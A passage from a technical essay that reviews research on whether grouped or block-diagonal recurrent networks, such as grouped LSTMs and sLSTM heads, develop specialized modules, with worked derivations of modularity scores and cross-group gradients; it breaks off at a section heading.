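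Goyal and colleagues added a competition between groups because the zeros in a block-diagonal matrix do not assign a process to each group. Their network consists of several small LSTMs or similar modules, each with its own weights. At every step, each module compares its current state with the input to produce an attention score. Only the highest-scoring modules read the input and update their states. The others keep their states unchanged, but the active modules can read from them through a second attention mechanism.

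In one experiment, the network read ten digits, waited through a stretch of blanks (50 in training, 200 in testing), and then had to reproduce the digits. The modular network made essentially no errors in any of the four configurations listed, which had five or six modules with two to four active at a time. An LSTM with 600 hidden units also learned the task perfectly at 50 blanks, but at 200 its cross-entropy rose from 0.00 to 3.56 (lower is better). A plot of the modules' activity showed a distinct pattern during the blanks, which Goyal and colleagues interpret as specialization over different parts of the sequence.

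The plot shows when modules updated, not what they stored. A simpler explanation for much of the success is that inactive modules keep their state exactly, so any digits they hold survive 200 blanks as easily as 50. A grouped LSTM has no rule that preserves state this way, so it would have to learn to hold its forget gates open.

Goyal and colleagues also trained versions without the competition for input and versions without communication between modules, and both did worse on the copying task. The version without competition is the closest to a grouped LSTM with some mixing, so its weaker result suggests separate recurrent weights were not enough for this kind of generalization. On Atari video games, removing the competition also lowered scores substantially, but the modular network still did better than an LSTM. Separate modules that exchange information may therefore help even without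 competition, though higher scores don't show that the modules had different functions. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* compares structure and competition more directly, in image classifiers.

### Heads that attend to different words

The most recent evidence comes from a transformer. Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, restricted how the attention heads of a small language model could exchange information, hoping to make each head easier to interpret. In their strictest setting, the matrices that carry content through the heads are block-diagonal. In an intermediate setting, heads can exchange content only through one adjustable number per pair. They trained networks in the intermediate setting with different numbers of heads and a fixed total width of 512. As the number of heads rose from 4 to 16, a score they call specialization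 rose from 0.42 to 0.85, and the validation loss fell slightly, from 2.86 to 2.80.

The score is

$$\frac{1}{H(H-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \left(1 - \frac{a_i^\top a_j}{\lVert a_i \rVert \, \lVert a_j \rVert}\right)$$

where $H$ is the number of heads and $a_i$ is the average attention pattern of head $i$, that is, how much weight it gives to each position in the text. The fraction is the cosine similarity of two patterns. The score is near 0 if all heads attend to the same positions and reaches 1 if no two heads overlap.

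An attention pattern shows where a head gets its information, but not what the head does with it. Two heads that attend to exactly the same word would have a score of 0, even if one passes on the word's grammatical number and the other its meaning. The score would be 1 for two heads that attend to different words, even if those words carry the same clue and the heads make the same contribution to the prediction.

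The score can also rise because heads become more selective. Two heads that each spread their attention evenly over ten words, five of them shared, have a similarity of 0.5. If each narrows its attention to a single word that the other ignores, the similarity falls to 0. In Kerce and Fox's networks, the average entropy of attention, a measure of how widely it is spread, fell from 3.2 to 2.1 as the number of heads grew. Because all of these networks had the same restriction on mixing, the trend can't isolate the restriction's effect.

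Kerce and Fox make a more direct comparison using coreference, the task of identifying what a pronoun or description refers to. They trained one network with block-diagonal attention and one with ordinary mixing, and measured how often each head attended most strongly to the correct earlier word. One head in the block-diagonal network did so in 48.3% of cases, while the heads in the ordinary network were more alike, at about 25% to 30%. Coreference is an identifiable sub-task, but the notable result comes from one head on one task, in a model with about 29 million parameters trained on grade-school teaching materials. Attending to the right word also doesn't prove that the network uses it.

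The heads of a grouped LSTM have no attention patterns, so neither measurement can be applied to them directly. The nearest equivalent of the specialization score would be how much the heads' gate activity differs over time, which would have the same weakness. For coreference, a researcher could remove one head at a time and check whether removing a particular head increases errors on pronouns much more than removing any other, but does not do the same for errors on other words.

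## Whether cutting connections is enough to make groups specialize

AlexNet had few filters on each card as well as missing connections, and the modules of Goyal and colleagues competed for the input, so neither shows what missing connections do by themselves. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (*Nature Communications*, 2025; first version 2021), Gabriel Béna and Dan Goodman varied the number of connections between two small recurrent modules and kept the rest of the network the same. The number ranged from one connection in each direction to all possible connections, and they measured whether each module kept to its own part of a task.

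### Two digits and one bit

Each module is a plain recurrent network without gates. In the main experiment, it has 25 units, all connected to one another. A fraction $p$ of the possible connections runs from each module to the other. Each module receives an image of a different handwritten digit. The images stay fixed for two to five time steps, so the modules have time to exchange information.

The network must name the first digit if both digits are odd or both are even, and the second digit otherwise. For 0 and 3, the answer is 3. Béna and Goodman also trained the networks on the opposite rule, because under one rule alone the first and second digits would not have been the answer equally often.

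This task is close to ideal for dividing labor between modules. Each module can recognize its own digit and send the other a single bit for whether that digit is odd or even. The other module needs only that bit to work out whether its own digit is the answer. But with many connections between the modules, training could also spread the full identity of both digits across both of them.

### Measuring structure and function

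The score $Q$ measures structural modularity. It is the share of connections that lie inside modules, minus the share that would lie there by chance if the same connections were rewired at random. Two modules of $n$ units have $2n^2$ internal connections and $2pn^2$ connections between them, so the internal share is $1/(1+p)$. By chance it would be one half. Therefore

$$Q = \frac{1}{1+p} - \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1-p}{2(1+p)}.$$

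For $p = 0.1$ this gives $0.9/2.2 = 0.409$, and for $p = 0.01$ it gives $0.99/2.02 = 0.490$.

| Fraction $p$ | Connections in each direction, 25 units per module | $Q$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 625 | 0 |
| 0.1 | about 62 | 0.409 |
| 0.01 | about 6 | 0.490 |
| 0.0016 | 1 | 0.498 |

A network with $Q = 0.409$, which is high given that the maximum for two modules is 0.5, still has about 62 connections in each direction between its modules for a message that needs only one bit. $Q$ doesn't reflect this because it depends on the proportion of connections that run between modules rather than their number, which affects how much information can pass.

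For functional specialization, Béna and Goodman froze each trained network and measured how strongly module $m$ was linked to digit $k$. They did this in three ways:

- **Probing:** They trained a new classifier to identify the digit from that module's hidden state alone. High accuracy means a strong link.
- **Ablation:** They trained a classifier on both modules' states and then blanked out one module. A large loss of accuracy on the digit means a strong link.
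- **Correlation:** They compared the module's hidden states for pairs of examples that shared the digit. If these states were more alike than those for pairs in general, the link was strong.

They combined the results into one index. If $M(m,k)$ is the strength of the link and $b$ is its value when there is no link (0.1 for guessing among ten digits), then

$$\bar M(m,k) = \frac{M(m,k)-b}{1-b}, \qquad F^m = \bar M(m,1) - \bar M(m,2), \qquad F = \frac{|F^A - F^B|}{2}.$$

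Suppose a probe of module A identifies A's own digit 95% of the time and B's digit 55% of the time. The normalized values are 0.944 and 0.5, so $F^A = 0.444$. If B is the mirror image, $F^B = -0.444$ and the index $F$ is 0.444. The index reaches 1 only if each module holds full information about one digit and none about the other.

The index is 0 if both modules recognize both digits, but also if one module recognizes both and the other recognizes neither. All three measures concern the information in a module. Even the ablation test uses a new classifier instead of the network's own output, so it can't show which of the network's answers would be wrong without that module.

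### Weak specialization until almost no connections remain

Even with $Q$ above 0.4, the modules specialized only weakly. All three measures rose sharply only as $Q$ approached its maximum. Accuracy on the whole task improved as connections were added, so the networks used the extra connections, but their modules became less specialized.

The three measures agree, which suggests that they capture something real, but the result still relies on $Q$ as the measure of structure. In a May 2024 preprint, Béna and Goodman concluded that structural modularity is not sufficient for designers who want specialized modules. In the published version, they wrote only that it "could prove insufficient" and added that $Q$ may not be the best measure of structural modularity.

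Béna and Goodman then varied the data, the resources and the wiring. The modules did not specialize when the two digits were usually the same. Part of this result may be an artifact of the measurement, since a probe can predict one digit from the other if its own examples contain the same correlation. The modules specialized more when their inputs were letters from two different sets, which made learning one set less useful for recognizing the other.

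Modules also specialized more when they had few units or few connections between them. A bottleneck of five units before the output had the same effect, perhaps because it limited how much processing the output layer could do. A shared output layer gave more specialization than two separate outputs. With separate outputs, the module with the highest value decided the answer, and networks often relied on one module for every decision, so that module had to recognize both digits. Béna and Goodman acknowledge that one module deciding while the other supplies context is also a division of labor, although their index does not capture it.

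Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, give a more exact account of what makes two variables separable. They analyze networks that encode variables with as little energy as possible, using units whose activity can't be negative. Suppose two uncorrelated variables each range from −1 to 1. A unit that encodes one of them needs an offset of 1 to stay nonnegative, so two such units have squared offsets that add up to 2. If both variables can be −1 at once, a single unit that encodes their sum needs an offset of 2, whose square is 4, so separate units use less energy. But if the sum never falls below −1.2, the mixed unit needs an offset of only 1.2, whose square is 1.44, so mixing uses less energy.

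In this theory, how much variables mix depends mostly on whether their extreme values can occur together. In tests with nonlinear networks, Dorrell and colleagues found that removing these combinations from the data caused much more mixing than adding correlations while keeping the combinations. If something similar holds for language, tense and grammatical number could be separable even if they are correlated, because every combination occurs. The theory is only a loose guide to grouped LSTMs, however, because it is about single units and an LSTM's hidden values can be negative.

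Béna and Goodman also found that specialization changes during a sequence. It dropped as soon as densely connected modules began to communicate. When one digit appeared before the other, the module whose own digit had not yet appeared began to specialize on the one already visible. An average over a whole sequence could hide such changes, so a test of LSTM groups should also compare individual time steps.

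### Why language resembles a shared input

The recurrent matrix of a strictly grouped LSTM layer has the maximum possible $Q$, which is $1 - 1/g$ for $g$ equal groups, or 0.875 for eight. Béna and Goodman always kept at least one connection in each direction between modules, so a layer with no connections between groups lies just outside the range they tested. Specialization rose steeply toward that end of the range, which is some evidence that the groups in such a layer would specialize.

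However, the steep rise comes from networks in which each module received only its own digit. When both modules received both images, specialization was substantially lower and depended mainly on module size. The modules specialized when they were too small for either to recognize both digits. The number of connections between modules matters less in this case because each module can get everything it needs directly from the input.

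A grouped language model is probably close to this shared-input condition. This is an inference from how these models receive words; Béna and Goodman did not test it. In an sLSTM with full input weights, every head reads the whole word vector, so the match is almost exact. A G-LSTM gives each group its own slice of the input, which is more like the separate-input condition, but the same word determines all the slices, as if the two modules received different photographs of the same digit. Each group can therefore learn about the whole text from its own slices, and experiments with matching digits also produced little specialization. Separate inputs like those that helped in the digit experiment are more plausible in a network whose groups receive signals from different sensors or body parts.

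This argument has two limits. First, a slice can identify a word without making all the word's properties equally easy to use. One slice might make grammatical number easy for the gates to detect, while another makes topic easy to detect. Training could create this difference even though the designer didn't build it in.

The second reason is capacity. A few dozen units can recognize two digits, but no single head can do everything involved in predicting text. Even a large LSTM group is therefore small relative to its task, and small modules did specialize with shared input. But predicting text has no single fixed list of sub-tasks to divide among the groups. Several groups could all learn the most common patterns, because those reduce the error most, and differ only in how they handle rarer ones. I therefore expect the groups to overlap partly in what they learn.

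Engineers can also undo the scarcity that grouping creates by using the saved weights to widen the layer. If they don't add groups, each group gets larger. The digit results suggest that this should make specialization less likely.

Parts of a network can specialize even when they share an input. *Modular Networks* (Kirsch, Kunze and Barber, 2018) trained a recurrent language model that selected one or three modules, from a set of 5 or 15, to apply at each word. The input was a word vector of 32 numbers. The modules came to specialize in certain grammatical and semantic contexts. But this model could send different contexts to different modules, whereas every group in an ordinary grouped LSTM processes every word.

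An undivided LSTM seems to have little tendency to keep two operations apart. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) trained networks to add or multiply two-digit numbers modulo 100, with an extra input specifying the operation. They then searched for a subset of the trained weights that was enough for one operation, and tested it on examples of the other. In a feed-forward network, the subset tended to perform its own operation whatever the extra input specified. In an LSTM, it tended to produce invalid answers, which suggests that the LSTM's two operations were more intertwined. If the same is true of LSTMs for language, dividing them into groups would have to create separate functions, because there would be few existing clusters for the groups to match.

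There don't seem to be any direct replications of Béna and Goodman's experiment, or any versions with LSTMs. An LSTM version would be easy to design, since their code accepts other kinds of module, such as GRUs. The most informative test for grouped language models would give both modules the same input, remove every connection between them, and vary the number of cells.

### Penalizing what two groups have in common

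Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025), in *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization*, took nearly the opposite approach, leaving two groups of units free to connect but training them to have statistically independent activity. They penalized an estimate of the mutual information between the groups, which measures how much knowing one group's state reduces uncertainty about the other's.

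Mutual information is hard to calculate for many units at once, so Tomoda and colleagues trained a second network, $T$, to tell real pairs of group states from pairs shuffled across time steps and examples. The estimate is

$$\hat I = \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[T] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}[e^{T}].$$

The second network learned to maximize this number, while the main network learned to minimize it along with its task error and the size of its weights. Because $\hat I$ estimates a lower bound, a low value can also mean that the second network failed to detect a dependence.

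In the first task, a small recurrent network without gates had to remember two bits. Brief pulses on four input channels switched each bit on or off, and both groups could receive all four channels. All 20 networks trained with the penalty succeeded, and so did all 20 trained without it. Their errors were similar, but their organization was very different:

| Working-memory task, mean of 20 runs | With penalty | Without penalty |
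|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.146 | 0.166 |
| How differently the groups correlated with the two outputs (0 to 1) | 0.623 | 0.072 |
| $Q$ of the correlations between units | 0.299 | −0.016 |

Most units responded to both bits without the penalty, but with it, one group typically held the first bit and the other held the second. The score for correlations between units is partly circular evidence, since the penalty directly discourages dependence between groups. The link between groups and outputs is more convincing, because the penalty didn't assign bits to groups or limit either group to one bit.

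Independence still did not guarantee a useful division. In 10 of the 20 runs with the penalty, the recurrent weight matrix did not develop a clear block structure. Tomoda and colleagues describe these runs as functionally specialized without matching weights, but in the example they analyze, one group handled both bits while the other had almost no connections and mostly produced noise. Noise is independent of nearly everything, so the network satisfied the penalty without dividing the task, and half of its units contributed almost nothing.

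The second task is closer to language modelling because both groups received the same mixed signal. A GRU had to separate the sum of two chaotic signals, from the Lorenz and Rössler systems, into its original parts. Its outputs explained 97% of the variation in the target signals on average. The penalty again made the groups' activity much more separate, but the output weights were only moderately specialized, with an index of 0.173 compared with 0.021 without the penalty. Each system has three components, and in some runs the groups didn't divide the six components neatly by system. Two groups can therefore have largely independent activity without each handling a part of the task that a person would recognize.

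In both tasks, activity separated earlier in training than the weights did. Without weight decay, the penalty on large weights, the GRU's activity remained just as modular, but its recurrent weights showed almost no block structure. Functional separation therefore did not need structural separation in these networks. The digit experiments show that even a large degree of structural separation can come with little functional separation.

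These results don't show how a grouped LSTM would respond to the penalty, because Tomoda and colleagues did not remove the connections between groups. Both experiments also used only two modules, which were small ungated networks or GRUs, and a toy task with two obvious parts. Text has many possible sub-tasks and no agreed list of them, so even defining the specialization index for eight LSTM heads would require choices that weren't needed in these experiments.

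### Letting training choose the connections

Limiting connections sometimes leads to functional parts even when the designer doesn't divide the network into groups. In *Brain-inspired wiring economics for artificial neural networks*, Zhang, Moore and colleagues (2025) placed 131 GRU units at random positions on a circle and allowed fewer than 10% of the possible recurrent connections. They penalized long or strong connections in the training loss and repeatedly replaced some connections during training. When they trained these GRUs to recognize activities such as walking and lying down, clusters of densely connected units formed.

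Zhang and colleagues then removed one cluster at a time. The damage varied more across activities and clusters than in networks trained without the wiring cost, and the differences were statistically significant with all three rewiring methods. This is evidence that structure and function can develop together, even when every unit can receive the whole input. However, greater variation doesn't necessarily mean that each cluster had a distinct function. Removing a larger cluster may simply do more harm, and a damaged classifier may give the same few answers for most inputs, which would hurt performance on some activities but not others.

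In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) found that sparse connections also help feed-forward networks specialize. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 300 units on five arithmetic rules, added a penalty that pushes weights to exactly zero, and scored how strongly the important weights served individual rules. A fairly strong penalty raised the median score in the deepest hidden block of weights from 0.277 to 0.883. The score in the first block changed much less. A penalty that shrinks weights without setting them to zero produced less specialization in the deeper blocks.

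Shi and colleagues also tested for functional specialization by keeping only the weights most important for one rule. The remaining network still did well on that rule but worse on the others. However, the parts found this way were sets of individual weights, which did not have to match any block of units.

In both studies, the connections that remained were determined by training. A block-diagonal matrix also has few connections, but the designer chooses them before training. Training can change what each block computes, but it can't move a block's boundary when a useful function needs units on both sides. The results from learned sparsity therefore give some support to the idea that having few connections promotes specialization, but much less to the idea that any particular set of blocks will match the specialization that develops.

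Rossigneux and Haroun's *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* supports this distinction in image classifiers. It compares a network trained to concentrate its weights inside predefined groups with a competitive network. Concentrating the weights reduced accuracy and did not give the groups meaningful roles. In the competitive network, only the most active group processed each image, and an added training term encouraged the network to use all its groups. There, related classes, such as breeds of dog, shared a group about three times as often as expected by chance, and accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of an ordinary network's.

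The balancing term in training is important because, with competition alone, a group that responds slightly more strongly gets more images, learns more from them, and can end up getting them all. An ordinary grouped LSTM has neither the competition nor the balancing term, so it isn't at risk of one group taking over in this way, but it also has no explicit pressure for groups to handle different inputs.

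### Functions spread across groups

All these tests could also miss functions that don't follow the chosen borders. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained recurrent networks on 11 cognitive tasks and looked for double dissociations, in which removing one part damages one task but not another, and removing a second part does the reverse. For two tasks with no shared computation, the best-known method of assigning units to tasks gave a dissociation score of 0.00 in networks that used the tanh function. Searching for a better assignment raised the score only to 0.08.

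The score rose to 0.37 when Saha and colleagues allowed each part to be a direction of activity across many units, and to 0.47 when they no longer required those directions to be at right angles. The tasks were already partly separable, but the separation did not follow individual units. Networks with a different activation function, softplus, scored 0.59 even when they removed whole units.

LSTMs also use tanh, so they could have a similar problem. Two LSTM groups might each carry part of the same two functions, with a later layer combining the parts. Removing either group would then damage both functions, and an experimenter who only removed whole groups would conclude that the functions were not separate. To distinguish this from a real lack of modularity, the experimenter would also have to remove patterns of activity that span groups.

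## How connections outside the recurrent matrix rejoin the groups

An experimenter who removes a group of hidden units needs to know which other parts of the network that group could have influenced. The zeros in a block-diagonal recurrent matrix show this only within a single layer. Most of the many other connections in a trained model link different groups.

### What the zeros guarantee

Let $S_t^k = (h_t^k, c_t^k)$ be everything that group $k$ carries from one step to the next, that is, its hidden state and cell state. With block-diagonal recurrent matrices, the gates of group $k$ depend only on $x_t$ and $h_{t-1}^k$, and the rest of the LSTM update works entry by entry. The group therefore has its own update rule,

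$$S_t^k = F^k(S_{t-1}^k, x_t).$$

Applying the rule repeatedly expresses $S_T^k$ in terms of an earlier state $S_t^k$ and the inputs in between. No other group's state ever enters the expression, so with the input sequence held fixed,

$$\frac{\partial S_T^A}{\partial S_t^B} = 0 \quad \text{for every } T \ge t.$$

Group B therefore can't influence group A within the layer, no matter how many steps pass, what the weights are, or whether the input weights are split too. Training signals sent backward through time don't cross between groups either. Li and colleagues point out that in their network of one-unit groups, the gradient through time can be computed separately for each unit. With larger groups, it can be computed separately for each group.

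The guarantee depends on holding the inputs fixed. If group B can change what the layer receives, it can change A.

### Four routes around the zeros

| Route | What B's activity can reach | Does it return to B's own layer? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared projection, fed back | Other groups in the same layer, one step later | Yes |
| Dense input weights in the next layer | All groups in the next layer, at the same step | No |
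| Feed-forward layers and the residual stream | All later layers, at the same step | No |
| Sampled token | All layers, from the next step on | Yes, but only during generation |

A shared projection $P$, like the one the G-LSTM's parameter counts imply, makes the recurrence dense. The gates receive $R\,P$ times the cell outputs, and $R\,P$ generally has no zero blocks even if $R$ does. Rearranging units between time steps also removes the guarantee that the groups stay separate, although it leaves many zeros in place.

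Each block of a modern network adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. Adding two vectors doesn't mix their entries, but a dense feed-forward layer can write information from one group into any position of the stream, and groups in later layers can receive it from there. Dense input weights and feed-forward layers only carry information to higher layers, so groups in the first layer still can't affect one another.

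When a language model generates text, all the groups help determine the next token, which then becomes the input to every group in the first layer. This route is narrow, since a token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most 15.6 bits, but Béna and Goodman's digit task needed only one bit. The route doesn't exist during ordinary training, because the next input comes from the training text whatever the model predicted. Two first-layer groups may therefore be separate when the model processes a fixed text but influence each other when it generates its own.

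### One disturbance in two layers

The derivative of a second-layer group with respect to a different first-layer group shows exactly what dense input weights change. Let $h_t^B$ be the hidden state of group B in the lower layer and $q_t^A$ that of group A in the upper layer. For each gate, let $W^{AB}$ be the block of the upper layer's input weights that runs from lower B to upper A. Differentiating the LSTM equations gives

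$$\frac{\partial q_t^A}{\partial h_t^B} = D_o W_o^{AB} + D_f W_f^{AB} + D_i W_i^{AB} + D_z W_z^{AB},$$

where each $D$ is a diagonal matrix. For the cell input, the diagonal entries are

$$D_z = \mathrm{diag}\big(o_t\,(1-\tanh^2 c_t)\; i_t\,(1-z_t^2)\big),$$

with all values taken from upper group A. Gates lie strictly between 0 and 1, and tanh lies strictly between −1 and 1, so every one of these entries is positive. If $W_z^{AB}$ has any nonzero weight and the other three cross-blocks are zero, the derivative can't be zero. With all four blocks present, it could vanish only if the terms canceled exactly, and there is no reason for training to arrange that for every input. If the upper layer's input weights are block-diagonal as well, all four cross-blocks are zero and so is the derivative.

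A linear example shows how the effect develops over time. Take two lower units, A and B, that each keep half of their previous state and add the input. Upper unit A also keeps half of its state and adds both lower units:

$$h_t^A = 0.5\,h_{t-1}^A + x_t, \qquad h_t^B = 0.5\,h_{t-1}^B + x_t, \qquad q_t^A = 0.5\,q_{t-1}^A + h_t^A + h_t^B.$$

Now increase $h^B$ by 1 at step 1, leave the inputs alone, and record how much each unit changes.

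| Change in | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Lower A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Upper A, dense input weights | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Upper A, split input weights | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower A, if a shared projection is added | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In the third row, the change at step 2 is half of upper A's earlier change plus the 0.5 that remains in lower B. At step 3 it is $0.5 + 0.25$. Because both layers have memory, the disturbance lasts longer in the upper layer than in the unit where it began. A researcher who disturbs one group and measures only at the same step would miss much of the effect.

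The last row changes the lower layer so that it adds a fifth of each unit's state to the other's before feeding the two states back. Lower A then responds one step after the disturbance, and the guarantee no longer holds even within the layer.

### Linear groups as a choice of coordinates

If a recurrence has no gates or other nonlinearity, dense maps before and after it can do everything that connections between groups do. Consider

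$$h_t = R\,h_{t-1} + W x_t, \qquad y_t = C\,h_t,$$

with a full matrix $R$. Suppose that $R = V \Lambda V^{-1}$, where $\Lambda$ is diagonal and holds the eigenvalues of $R$, and the columns of $V$ are its eigenvectors. Multiply the first equation by $V^{-1}$ and define $\tilde h_t = V^{-1} h_t$. The result is

$$\tilde h_t = \Lambda\,\tilde h_{t-1} + (V^{-1}W)\,x_t, \qquad y_t = (CV)\,\tilde h_t.$$

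This network gives exactly the same outputs as the original when it starts from $\tilde h_0 = V^{-1}h_0$. Its recurrent matrix is diagonal, so each unit is its own group, and all the mixing happens in the two dense maps $V^{-1}W$ and $CV$.

For example, suppose two units each keep 0.5 of their own state and receive 0.3 of the other's at each step. The sum of the two states then keeps 0.8 of its previous value, and their difference keeps 0.2. A network with one unit for the sum and another for the difference can therefore compute the same function without any connection between the units.

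In a linear layer between dense maps, block structure alone is thus a choice of coordinates. We can't infer from it whether the task has separate parts, because a network without the blocks can compute the same thing. The eigenvalues, which determine how fast each component of the memory fades, don't depend on the coordinates. In the example, they are 0.8 and 0.2 in either set of coordinates.

Two complications arise in the proof. The first is that eigenvalues can be complex. They then come in pairs, and each pair corresponds to a 2-by-2 real block that shrinks and rotates two numbers:

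$$r\begin{pmatrix}\cos\theta & -\sin\theta\\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta\end{pmatrix}.$$

In *Real-Time Recurrent Learning using Trace Units in Reinforcement Learning*, Elelimy, White and colleagues (2024) built a recurrent layer from such blocks. They also trained an ordinary three-unit recurrent network on a small prediction task and found that its recurrent matrix had two complex eigenvalues on more than three quarters of the training steps. Restricting units to real self-connections would therefore rule out many of the matrices that arise during training. Many asymmetric matrices also have only real eigenvalues, so the paper's claim that a real diagonal assumes a symmetric recurrent matrix is too strong.

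The other complication is that some matrices have too few independent eigenvectors to be diagonalized. *RotRNN* (2024) notes that an arbitrarily small change to the entries can make any matrix diagonalizable. However, $V^{-1}$ can then contain very large numbers, so the equivalence may have little practical use for such a matrix.

Li and colleagues gave their own version of this result for the IndRNN, whose units have only self-connections. They stacked two layers, removed the activation functions and set the second layer's recurrent weights to zero. If $W_f$ and $W_s$ are the input weights of the two layers, $u$ contains the first layer's recurrent weights, and $W_s$ is invertible, the second layer's output follows

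$$h_t = W_s W_f\, x_t + W_s\,\mathrm{diag}(u)\,W_s^{-1}\, h_{t-1}.$$

This is an ordinary linear recurrent network with a dense recurrent matrix. Li and colleagues conclude that any linear recurrent network with a diagonalizable matrix is a special case of a two-layer IndRNN, but because $u$ is real, their construction covers only matrices with real eigenvalues. It excludes a 90-degree rotation, for example, whose eigenvalues are not real and remain so after a small perturbation.

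With 128 inputs and 128 units per layer, a one-layer dense RNN has 32,768 weights, excluding biases, and a two-layer IndRNN has 33,024. The IndRNN has no recurrent connections between units, but its second layer uses as many weights to mix the first layer's outputs as the dense network has in its recurrent matrix.

Linear recurrence can work well in practice. In *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences* (Orvieto, Smith and colleagues, 2023), six-layer networks with nonlinear feed-forward blocks between the recurrent layers were more accurate with linear recurrence than with tanh. Accuracy rose from 43.9% to 50.4% on ListOps, a test of nested list operations, and from 69.9% to 72.2% on classifying images one pixel at a time. Orvieto and colleagues then switched to a complex diagonal recurrence, which sped up training without making the network less expressive.

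### Why gates fix the coordinates

The proof fails for a nonlinear recurrence because the matrix $V$ would have to satisfy $f(Vx) = Vf(x)$ for every $x$, where $f$ is the activation function. Suppose $f$ applies tanh to each entry. If $x$ has a single nonzero entry $a$, every weight $v$ that multiplies it must satisfy $\tanh(va) = v\tanh(a)$, which is true only when $v$ is 0, 1 or −1. A row also can't have two nonzero weights. For example, if both weights and their inputs are 1, $\tanh(1)+\tanh(1)$ is 1.52, but $\tanh(2)$ is 0.96. The only invertible matrices left are those that renumber units, flip their signs, or both.

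Elelimy and colleagues proved that, even for symmetric recurrent matrices, an activation function preserves the equivalence only if it commutes with every rotation and reflection of the state. Functions that rescale the whole vector according to its length meet this condition, but the usual functions, which act on each entry separately, do not.

There are two more obstacles to diagonalizing an LSTM. One change of coordinates can make its four recurrent matrices diagonal only if they share eigenvectors, and there is no reason to expect that of separately trained matrices. The forget gate also multiplies each memory cell by its own number. In the new coordinates, that multiplication becomes $V^{-1}\,\mathrm{diag}(f_t)\,V$, which is usually a full matrix that changes at every step, so the gates would reintroduce the connections removed from $R$.

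Dividing an LSTM into groups is therefore more than a choice of coordinates. A grouped LSTM followed by a dense layer generally isn't equivalent to an ungrouped LSTM, though it may approximate one well. Li and colleagues leave open how their network relates in theory to a nonlinear dense one. Losing exact equivalence doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy. When Elelimy and colleagues put a nonlinearity inside their recurrence, the network did as well as the linear version or better.

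### A network split from end to end

At the opposite extreme, a designer can make every input matrix block-diagonal too and leave out shared projections, mixing layers and any normalization across groups. The network then consists of $K$ separate networks up to its output. An ordinary output layer adds their contributions, so the score for word $w$ is $\ell(w) = \sum_k \ell^k(w)$, where $\ell^k(w)$ depends only on group $k$. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating and normalizing them, and the exponential of a sum is a product. If $p^k$ is the distribution that group $k$'s scores would give alone, the prediction is

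$$p(w) = \frac{\prod_k p^k(w)}{\sum_v \prod_k p^k(v)}.$$

Statisticians call this a product of experts. An ordinary ensemble usually averages its members' probabilities instead. Suppose two groups give three possible words the probabilities (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.1, 0.4). The products are 0.25, 0.04 and 0.04, and dividing by their sum gives 0.76, 0.12 and 0.12. The combined network therefore gives the first word a higher probability than either group does, whereas an average would have left it at 0.5.

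Treating $p^k$ as group $k$'s own prediction requires caution. The output layer usually has a bias for each word, which can make common words more likely, and the choice of which group to assign that bias to changes the separate distributions but not the combined one.

Adding scores also limits what separate groups can express. Suppose group A stores one bit, $a$, and group B another, $b$, and word 1 should score higher than word 2 when the bits differ and lower when they match. The difference between the two words' scores has the form $\alpha(a) + \beta(b)$. Over the two cases in which the bits differ, these differences add up to $\alpha(0)+\beta(1)+\alpha(1)+\beta(0)$, which must be positive. The two cases in which the bits match give the same sum, which must now be negative, so no output weights can satisfy both conditions. One group would have to store both bits, or a later nonlinear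 layer would have to combine them.

The $K$ networks are separate when they run on a given text, but they don't train separately. For the usual loss, the negative logarithm of the correct word's probability, the gradient with respect to any group's score is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \ell^k(w)} = p(w) - \mathbf{1}[w \text{ is correct}],$$

where $p$ is the combined prediction. In the example, if the first word is correct, its score gets an error signal of −0.24 in both groups. Group B would have received −0.50 if it had been training alone. Because A already gives the correct word some support, B has less left to learn from that example.

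This coupling resembles the cascade of Sivakumar and colleagues, in which each new network learned from the error that earlier ones left. The coupling only weakly encourages groups to learn different things, because they all start at the same time and receive the same error signal, so they could instead share the easy predictions. During generation, the groups also interact through the sampled token. If group B's probabilities change to (0.1, 0.5, 0.4), the second word becomes the most likely, at 0.69, and group A will probably receive a different input at the next step.

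### Through an sLSTM block

Real models are rarely split this thoroughly. Pöppel and colleagues diagram an sLSTM block with four heads in *xLSTM*, and its steps show where the heads meet:

1. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of the whole incoming vector and divides by its standard deviation.
2. An optional convolution over the last four time steps prepares the signals for the input and forget gates.
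3. Block-diagonal input layers send a separate slice to each head.
4. The recurrence runs inside each head.
5. A second normalization treats each head's output separately.
6. A gated feed-forward layer expands the combined output by a factor of 4/3, applies a nonlinearity and shrinks it again.
7. A residual connection adds the result to the stream that continues to the next block.

Most of the mixing happens in the feed-forward layer. Its dense weights can combine features from all four heads, and its nonlinearity can compute functions that a sum of scores can't, such as whether two bits differ. The next block again divides its input into slices, but each slice can now contain information from every earlier head. Block-diagonal input weights therefore don't give the heads of later blocks separate sources of information.

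Normalization across the whole vector links the heads more weakly. If the vector is (1, −1, 1, −1), with the first two numbers from head A and the last two from head B, its standard deviation is 1 and normalization leaves it unchanged. If B's numbers grow to 3 and −3, the standard deviation rises to 2.24 and normalization shrinks A's numbers to 0.45 and −0.45. Even in a stack with no dense layers, one head could therefore scale another's signal up or down.

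None of these steps sends information back to the heads of the same block, so on a fixed text, removing one head changes the activity of heads only in later blocks. A drop in accuracy could come from losing that head's direct contribution to the output or from disturbing later heads that relied on it. Restoring the later heads' original activity while keeping that head removed can distinguish the two.

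### The cost of separation with and without mixing

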